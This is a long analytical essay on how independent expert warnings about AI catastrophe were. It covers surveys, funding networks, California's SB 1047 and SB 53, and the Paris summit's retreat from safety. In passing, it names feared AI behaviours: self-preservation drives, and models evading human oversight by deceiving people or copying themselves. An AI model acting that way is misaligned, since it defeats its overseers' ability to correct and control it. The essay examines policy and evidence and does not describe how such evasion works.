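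Most respondents did not know the safety literature. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what the term means. Many experts had apparently reached this conclusion without the texts that made it famous, either by their own reasoning or by hearing it from colleagues and the press. The survey does not distinguish between these two groups, and only the experts who reasoned for themselves add independent judgements.

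The least concerned people were also the least familiar with the safety concepts. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than people), 15% thought that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who did not know about it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but that correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

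### Does knowledge raise concern?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research more than from disagreeing with it. If so, teaching sceptics the arguments should worry them. The survey roughly tested this by giving each respondent one of four passages at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* news article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the rise could have been due to chance, and very different passages had similar effects. With about 20 readers per passage, Field could have detected only a large effect, and five minutes of reading can't teach much about a subject. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that knowledge raises concern.

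Worried people may seek out the concepts. The few safety researchers in the sample know the vocabulary because of their work, and most of them came from a fellowship for people who had already chosen that work. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a scale where 5 is strong agreement, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A group this unusual could produce much of a −0.23 correlation even if knowledge made no difference to anyone else. Some sceptics also knew the arguments and rejected them. One complained that extending Moore's law as naively as the passage extended its trend would lead to transistors of impossible size.

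Bengio's history fits neither account neatly. He had known Russell's argument for years but became alarmed only when the chatbots led him to expect advanced AI sooner. Knowing the argument may still explain why the chatbots alarmed him more than they alarmed other people. Timing seems to matter in the survey too. In it, 42% agreed that AI surpassing the best human scientists was too far off to be worth worrying about, and that answer correlated strongly with several others.

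If people usually become worried before they learn the concepts, learning the same concepts doesn't make their shared worry better evidence. Their shared worry may be worse evidence if they picked up the worry and the vocabulary in the same place.

### The same authorities

There is little direct evidence that signatories deferred to Hinton or Bengio. The organisers of the May statement showed it to Hinton early, so later signatories could have followed him, but this doesn't show that any did. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, signed the pause letter because its sentiment "on average" matched his own. Russell co-wrote a leading textbook on AI, and readers in Field's survey found his passage the most convincing of the four, but it barely changed their views.

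People rarely say they are copying others, however, and their views can grow more alike without their meaning to. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who could see others' predictions gave more strongly correlated ones, which can make a crowd less accurate. Even strangers share errors because they watch the same news and browse the same websites, according to *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018). By May 2023 most AI researchers had probably read about the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, so their opinions were probably more correlated than in March, though we don't know by how much.

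### The same funders and friends

Critics argue that a small, well-funded network promoted the fear of extinction. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the influence of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna largely finance. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and gives high priority to preventing human extinction. Through the non-profit Horizon Institute, Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Late in 2022 it had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement a few months later.

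The network also included some of the companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and signed the statement, was a former roommate of Open Philanthropy's former head. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote a White House blueprint for AI rights, told Politico that the warnings were "speculative science fiction" and asked what evidence supported them.

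Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, took the argument further in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. She calculated that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on AI extinction risk. By her figures, Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's money, and Elon Musk nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Weiss-Blatt by then put the total above $1 billion and called the movement "top down". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, used her research to blame public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

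AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects that effective altruism and its allies receive "outsized resources". The AI Now Institute argued that philanthropic and government interest in extinction risk drew attention from present harms and tied governments more closely to the industry.

The critics' strongest evidence concerns the attention policymakers gave to AI risk. Jeff Alstott, an effective altruist at the think tank RAND, said he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff. He worked on it around the time Open Philanthropy gave RAND over $5 million to study AI risk, although RAND denied that funders influence its work. After Alstott and others testified, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul". Legislators who heard the same warning from a fellow, a think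 tank and a witness could easily have taken it for three separate opinions.

Open Philanthropy replied that many of its grantees do not share its worries about catastrophe. Horizon said it did not screen fellows for their beliefs. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had sought candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing "ideological diversity". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, complained that the same reporter treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as possibly nefarious.

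The funding explains much less about the best-known signatories. Hinton had made his name decades before this money existed, neither he nor Bengio needed a donor's approval, and both gave something up to speak out. A reader commenting on Weiss-Blatt's article cited Hinton's resignation and asked, "How's that for grift?" But Bengio wasn't a complete outsider, since he had advised the Future of Life Institute on its letter, and this defence doesn't cover Amodei.

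The evidence that the early signatories of the pause letter judged independently is mixed. Personal ties mattered in recruiting them. Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred with public addresses and then nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT, 143 people in all, which suggests that at least forty or so had links to the university where Max Tegmark, the institute's president, teaches. But the signatories they interviewed came from five continents, worked in the field they were asking to slow down, and were excited about its uses in medicine and education. Several were retired or nearly so and had less to lose by speaking out.

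Most of them also did not expect the apocalypse described in the letter, as Weiss-Blatt noted. If donors had been spreading fear of extinction, they had failed with these people. The letter therefore represented far fewer judgements that AI might cause extinction than it had signatures, even before allowing for correlation between those judgements.

### Weaker evidence can still be evidence

Even if every signatory had the same funder and had read the same book, it would not follow that AI is safe. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, similarly told Roytburg that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious is no argument against it. The less independent the signatories were, the less their agreement adds to the judgement of any one of them, and at worst it adds nothing. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that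 any number of perfectly correlated experts are as accurate as one of them, so even then the warnings would count as one expert's judgement, which is still some evidence.

If each judgement is right 70% of the time, as in the earlier examples, ten independent judgements would make someone nearly certain that the warning was warranted. If they then learned that the 350 signatories amounted to only two independent judgements, their confidence should fall to about 84%. It should fall below 50% only if they also saw evidence against the warning itself, such as experiments showing that capable systems reliably accept correction.

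Sharing evidence also differs from copying, even where the formula gives the same number for both. Researchers who tested GPT-4 themselves could each have found a mistake in the case for worry, so their agreement means that many people looked for one and did not find it. Someone who signed because Hinton had signed did not add to that checking.

They would also change their minds for different reasons. If Hinton announced that he had been wrong, the copier would lose his only reason for concern, while the researchers would want to know what Hinton had found. A long stall in AI progress would reassure the researchers directly, but the copier might not change his mind until Hinton did. Barto's objection about badly specified objectives would still apply in either case, because it depends on neither Hinton's reputation nor the pace of progress.

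## The veto of California's SB 1047 in 2024

People who feared AI catastrophe mostly collected signatures in 2023, but in 2024 some of them sought a law. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. If much of the concern came from people copying one another, such a prominent defeat could have started a reversal.

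### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning such a system (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed in the statute and changed only with inflation.

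The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and any other harm of similar gravity. These harms did not have to be permanent or worldwide, so someone could support the bill while thinking human extinction very unlikely.

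Before training a model of this size, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make it possible to shut down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would have had to report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the computing cost, or up to 30% for a repeat. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those penalties would have been at most $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

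The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. In August Scott Wiener, the San Francisco senator who wrote the bill, amended it heavily after advice from industry. He dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, along with the penalty of perjury, and he changed the developer's duty from giving "reasonable assurance" against harm to taking "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine even though the bill was weaker, which suggests that the summer's campaign against it had some effect a month before the veto.

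### Who disputed the risk and who disputed the bill

Scientists were divided much as they had been in 2023. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, and the bill the bare minimum. The bill had no licensing regime, so it was less demanding than the licensing that Altman had supported before the US Senate in May 2023. Some investors had dismissed the bill's scenarios as science fiction. The four professors replied that, in that case, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But audits and protocols cost money whether or not the harm ever happens, so companies could have reason to object even if the scenarios were fiction.

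In Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues' *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024), 81 academics wrote that they held differing views about the bill and the risks but all wanted it to become law. The signatures probably represent far fewer than 81 separate judgements, since about a third of the signatories worked or studied at the University of California, Berkeley, where Russell teaches. Bengio, Hinton and Tegmark had all signed warnings about AI the year before, and the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors.

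On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI also wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed it or objected to parts of it, so signatories who still worked there were publicly contradicting their employers. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of sincere concern than those of laboratory staff on the extinction statement, which the heads of three laboratories had also signed.

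LeCun and Ng, who had refused to sign the extinction statement, opposed the bill. LeCun thought it would kill open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Ng preferred rules on particular abuses such as deepfake pornography. Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist at Stanford, also opposed it. Bengio (2024) replied to her in Fortune that the bill's requirements were light.

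The companies mostly argued about the bill's design. Anthropic at first declined to support the bill as it stood. After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Dario Amodei, who signed that letter, considered catastrophic risks the most serious risks from AI and thought that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. He still had doubts about provisions such as the auditors' powers and the attorney general's right to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. He suggested that experts disagreed about the bill because fast progress makes rules urgent but also means that nobody yet knows which precautions work best.

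OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing advanced models safely but argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, which federal agencies could manage better than California. He also feared that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers and companies away. Kwon did not deny that AI could help someone build a weapon, and his argument makes little sense unless that danger is real enough to need national security agencies.

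Some opponents did dispute the danger. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination and job losses. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. She also raised objections that did not depend on this view. She wrote that nobody had yet developed standard tests for critical harm, that fear of liability would stop companies from releasing open models, and that nobody would build a product on a model its developer could switch off at any time. The final text partly addressed this last objection by limiting the shutdown duty to models that the developer still controlled.

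Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, made similar complaints to Newsom on 15 August, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Trade groups went further in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), calling the harms "entirely theoretical" and quoting academic research that large language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". That research concerned systems like ChatGPT, whereas the bill's academic supporters said it covered models that had used more computing power than any then in existence.

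### The veto message

Newsom's main objection in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was to how the bill chose which models to regulate. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He had a point, since the $100 million floor would have kept the state agency from ever regulating a cheap but dangerous model. But if small models may also be dangerous, the danger is wider than the bill assumed, which is a better reason for a broader bill than for no bill.

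He also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model, such as whether it would make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. A large system would have faced strict standards even for the most basic functions. This objection applies better to harms that come from a particular use, such as biased hiring, than to the bill's critical harms, because the same model that answers routine questions for a shop might help another customer design a weapon.

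Newsom's third complaint was about evidence. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, and he pointed to work already under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. He could have wanted better evidence whether he thought the risk was large or small.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties. He disagreed with anyone who thought there was "no problem here to solve", and he never claimed that a catastrophe was unlikely.

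Some of his wording, however, may imply that the threats in SB 1047 were neither known nor actual. He contrasted the bill with others he had signed on "specific, known risks", and he wrote of protecting people against "actual threats". His phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" also appears in Lofgren's August letter. If his staff took it from her, this scepticism was partly hers.

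### Lobbying and politics

The companies and their allies put heavy pressure on Newsom. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that prominent people in the industry, many of whom had raised safety concerns themselves, were now dismissing such worries as science fiction. They had also recruited Lofgren, Representative Ro Khanna and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi to help defeat the bill. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. It is reasonable to suspect that the pressure influenced him, but there is no direct evidence of how much.

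The campaign can be read as proof that the companies never meant what they said in 2023. The AI Now Institute observed that Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was essential to lobbying against a minor safety measure within fifteen months, and concluded that the earlier agreement on guardrails had been superficial. An investor's commentary, Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, argued nearly the opposite. If warnings of catastrophe had been a ploy to burden smaller rivals, large companies should have welcomed SB 1047, which would have hurt their open-source competitors, but they opposed it or tried to weaken it.

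The bill is good evidence against that particular ploy. It doesn't show that the warnings were sincere, because a company might like the publicity of seeming to build something immensely powerful but not want the liability. The simplest explanation is that executives' views on regulation changed when it threatened their own interests, even if their private estimates of the risk stayed the same.

*Vibe shifts* also offers reasons for the cooler mood that are unrelated to money. By late 2024, governments had set up institutes to test new models, and many of the most alarming predictions about dangerous capabilities had not come true. If concern fell because those predictions had not come true, that would not be an unwinding.

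### What the polls measured

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians on the bill three times. Support was about 59% in July, 65% in early August and 70% in late August, each with a margin of error of four or five points. A poll for the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, found that 77% of Californians supported requiring safety tests for AI models. A national YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, the parent organisation of another sponsor, found 78% support among registered voters. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour, 46% against and 26% neutral.

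The polls' results differed largely because of their questions. The Chamber told people that the bill would create a new state agency, that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave the state. Critics had good reason to call this badly biased, since only a developer that had spent $100 million on computing could face a $10 million penalty for a first violation. The sponsors' polls were not neutral either, since their questions mentioned biological weapons and a shutdown of the power grid but no costs or objections.

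A gap of about 50 points suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion of the bill and reacted to whatever the pollster had just told them. Kuran and Sunstein would expect this of people without evidence of their own. The majorities reported by the sponsors therefore gave legislators little protection, because an opponent with a vivid story about startups leaving California could probably have changed many minds.

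### The laws that followed

Supporters of the bill did not treat the veto as a judgement on the risk. Its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised the same day to keep working on AI safety legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Wiener introduced a successor, SB 53, on 7 January 2025.

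Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of academics for advice. Its leaders included Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who report dangers. These recommendations contributed to another bill on catastrophic risk.

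SB 53 follows this approach closely. It requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how they apply national and international safety standards, creates a procedure for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's mandatory annual audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Legislators gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8, close to the Senate's 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it became the first American law to address catastrophic risks from AI.

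New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which imposes transparency, safety and reporting duties on developers of the largest models. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it. Illinois legislators also took up the subject in SB 315. The states acted after the federal government had turned against AI regulation in January 2025, which makes it harder to argue that they were simply following the national mood.

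Independent auditing returned to California law on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for it. SB 813 had divided people who wanted stricter rules. The AI Now Institute objected that the draft of early 2025 let companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate to shield themselves from lawsuits. *The Merits of SB 813*, signed by Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lessig and others, called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". All four had written the August 2024 letter, and they were still campaigning for laws on AI risk after the veto. Russell also supported SB 53, claiming in a press release from Scott Wiener's office that researchers and the heads of major AI companies agreed that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future.

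The veto therefore delayed legislation on catastrophic risk in California by a year and considerably weakened it. Two years after the veto, the state had restored a version of the audits but not the other duties that companies had fought hardest. The issue quickly regained its prominence in policy debate, but legislators' willingness to impose costs on companies recovered only in part.

### How hard a test the veto was

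The veto gave the public little evidence about the risk of AI catastrophe. Newsom had no private evidence about it, and the reasons he gave concerned the bill. People who thought the warnings were justified should have been about as confident in them the next day. Their concern might still have collapsed after a series of good experiments showed that advanced AI systems are easy to control.

The veto was a harder test for people who go by what others appear to think, such as legislators with no technical background. They saw a Democratic governor side with the industry and several senior members of his party against two of the most famous scientists in the field. A cascade of concern among them could easily have reversed at this point. Instead, the vote margin in Sacramento hardly changed for the later bill, SB 53, and New York passed a law of its own. SB 53's softer terms and Wiener's persistence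 probably explain some of this, since a determined sponsor can keep a subject alive even when his colleagues lose interest.

The public record contains the least evidence about ordinary researchers. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig were among the most committed people on the list, and it would have been surprising if the veto had changed their minds. A doctoral student who signed the academics' letter and later came to think the whole subject overblown would probably not have announced it. A confidential survey of AI researchers in December 2024, less than three months after the veto, is a far better place to look for any such people than the list of who supported the next bill.

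## The Paris summit of 2025 and the retreat from safety in policy

National governments were also paying less attention to AI catastrophe around the time of Newsom's veto. The change became obvious at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park. Governments that had warned of catastrophic harm fifteen months earlier now mostly discussed investment, jobs and energy. It is less clear whether they had changed their minds about the risk.

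### Four summits

Governments met at Bletchley for an "AI Safety Summit". In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they said the danger of the most capable models came from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want.

Governments became more specific about severe AI risks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. They also agreed to develop shared thresholds, the levels of capability at which risks become severe without safeguards,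 and to have proposals ready to discuss before the French summit. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the agreement.

France then renamed the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" and chaired it with India. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists its priorities as wider access to AI, openness, innovation, good jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. A year later, India called its own summit the "AI Impact Summit". The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) covers themes such as skills, science and affordable access to AI, and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

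| Summit | Main subjects | Severe risks in the agreed text | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks of the most advanced models | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; loss of control | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades oversight | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK but not China |
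| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Investment, public-interest AI, work, energy | None | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, development and adoption | None | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China |

Sources differ slightly on the number of signatories for the last two summits, probably because some governments signed late. Climate Action reported 61 countries for Paris, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations for New Delhi.

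Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 are on the Canadian list for Paris and 26 endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Nearly the same governments therefore endorsed a warning of catastrophe and, just over two years later, a text without one. None of these declarations was binding, so signing one committed a government to very little. They are therefore weak evidence both that governments were ever very worried and that they had stopped worrying by New Delhi. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that safety and trust were "at the centre" in New Delhi, according to the Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*. That is hard to reconcile with the declaration, whose only section on the subject recommends technical solutions, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.

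### What became of the Seoul agreements

The Paris signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not mention thresholds, weapons or loss of control. The only AI risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity".

The programme also gave safety little room, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who had wanted the summits to produce binding commitments. He wrote that, from the opening address, speakers told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Participating organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh was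 a disappointed supporter of the earlier summits, but the published statement supports his main point.

The omission was not an oversight. A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups had spent seven months preparing for the summit. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs Singh and Verdier, listed safety frameworks among the subjects the group covered.

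The companies acted on the Seoul agreements more than the governments did. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI and xAI, had promised that before the Paris summit they would publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and which risks they would consider intolerable. According to a British government press release, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

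All the major Western laboratories had issued safety frameworks by the time of the summit, as the blogger thezvi acknowledged in an otherwise scathing post, *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. Their quality varied. Microsoft planned to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and to stop development if the danger became severe enough. Amazon counted the ability to fully replace human researchers as a critical capability. xAI's draft named the tests it would use for dangerous knowledge but not the scores that would trigger precautions. The Chinese company DeepSeek had no framework. The Paris statement provided no way to check whether companies followed their frameworks.

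### Vance's speech and the two refusals

On the second day, the American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not safety, the word the British hosts had put in the name of the first summit. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

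Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also said that regulation often helped the companies that asked for it, so governments should ask who would benefit when "a massive incumbent" wanted a safety rule. But the largest AI companies had mostly opposed or tried to weaken SB 1047 six months earlier, so their self-interest is a poor explanation of the demand for rules on catastrophic risk. Vance invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them, but said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws on US tech companies".

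Most of Vance's argument was about the cost of regulation, and someone could accept all of it and still think a catastrophe fairly likely. Near the end he said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", a line that RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) quoted with approval, but that governments had to focus on the opportunity. He also insisted, when talking about jobs, that AI would "never replace human beings", which is hard to believe while also expecting the systems that Bengio and Hinton feared. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation.

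The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement. By its own account, the British government refused because the statement did too little about serious risks. The prime minister's spokesman said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A footnote in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limited the text to civil uses of AI, but earlier summits had the same limit, and the Seoul signatories still discussed biological weapons. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

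The US government's reasons are less clear. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports wide speculation that the administration disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. He also cites a report in the Times that the Americans insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the United Nations but not existential risk. The French hosts may have left out existential risk without American pressure, since their summit gave it almost no attention.

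Counting signatures therefore groups together two governments with nearly opposite complaints. Britain's explanation also looks weaker now, because a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has no more about global governance than the Paris statement and very little about security. The United States endorsed it too, so Britain may have cared more about staying close to Washington than its spokesman suggested.

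### The wider retreat

Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. After Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A few months later, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In June, G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that did not contain the word "safety". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) contrasts this with the G7's 2023 code of conduct, which covered tests for models that could replicate themselves. The main worries in the 2025 statement were strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology.

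According to Kraus, G7 members were enthusiastic about AI from 2016 to 2018, became cautious after ChatGPT and returned to enthusiasm in 2025. On this reading, the alarm of 2023 was unusual, and governments went back to treating AI like most other profitable technologies.

Many of his other examples have little to do with catastrophe. Companies let a pledge on AI and elections expire at the end of 2024, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and NATO planned to bring new technology into use within 24 months of identifying a need. Some American conservatives also used "AI safety" to mean left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused a non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" aligned with censorship about race and gender. Britain's renamed institute said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, which leaves it more focused on the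 misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. A government could make changes like these without thinking AI catastrophe any less likely.

Other work on severe risks continued. The first International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, came out shortly before the Paris summit, as governments had planned at Seoul. Governments that can read the evidence for themselves have less reason to infer it from one another's choices, though if they all depended on one report, they would share any mistakes in it. Kraus also mentions joint testing by several national institutes, the first AI dialogue between Britain and China, and an agreement in Singapore on priorities for safety research. Chinese experts came to Paris to call for cooperation on AI risk. Kraus thought such efforts were "increasingly the exception", though he wrote this in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53.

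### Whether governments had learned anything about the risk

A retreat would have been reasonable if governments had learned that advanced AI was less dangerous than they had feared. But most of the proposed causes would have led to a retreat however dangerous AI was.

The change of government in Washington is the most obvious explanation. Voters did not choose Trump because of new research on AI control, and his administration's hostility to international agreements extended to trade, health and climate. But the change cannot explain France's position, because France began planning its summit before the American election. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. In late 2023, at about the time it signed the Bletchley declaration, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the makers of such models should regulate themselves rather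 than face binding rules.

Economic competition better explains France's position. French organisers hoped that the Paris summit would attract investment to Europe, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in private investment there, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion fund. A government that expects its rivals to press ahead has more to lose economically from caution, but this doesn't make AI less dangerous. The danger may even grow, because companies in a race have less time to test their systems.

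DeepSeek's R1 model intensified this worry in January 2025. It contributed to record losses in the shares of the chip maker Nvidia, and an influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The release was a fully public signal, since everyone could try the model, and it showed people that a Chinese company was closer to the leading American companies than they had thought. This is a reason to doubt that one country's restrictions would achieve much, but not a reason to think powerful AI is safe. If more companies can build such systems, preventing misuse becomes harder.

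Lobbying probably influenced France as well. Cédric O, a former digital minister under Macron and a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, warned in 2023 that compliance costs under the AI Act "could kill Mistral". A company worried about costs would lobby against regulation whether its models were dangerous or harmless, so its opposition gives ministers almost no evidence about the danger, even though the company knows things about its models that they do not.

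Doubt about the risk itself is the only cause on the list that could have made the retreat reasonable. Kraus notes growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable, and OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue by mid-2025. Revenue shows that people want today's systems, but it doesn't show whether anyone could control much more capable ones. More than two years had also passed since ChatGPT's release without a catastrophe. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but the people who signed the 2023 statement were mostly afraid of later systems. Few of them would have expected a disaster by early 2025, so its absence does little to show that they were wrong.

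Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in the three months before the summit AI systems had done astonishingly well on hard tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The heads of leading laboratories expected AI to match or exceed the best human minds within a few years. They had products to sell, but the test results did not depend on their claims. If faster progress brings the danger closer, as Bengio thought in 2023, governments should have become more concerned over the winter of 2024–25. Instead they gave the danger less attention, and no new evidence about the risk seems to justify the change.

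### Whether governments copied one another

Governments might have retreated partly because they saw others do it. On the surface, the retreat fits the cascade model fairly well. Governments acted at different times and in public, and many of their choices were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign a statement or rename an institute. France changed course first, the Trump administration followed, and then Britain renamed its institute and the G7 issued its statement. Vance also asked other countries to follow the American example.

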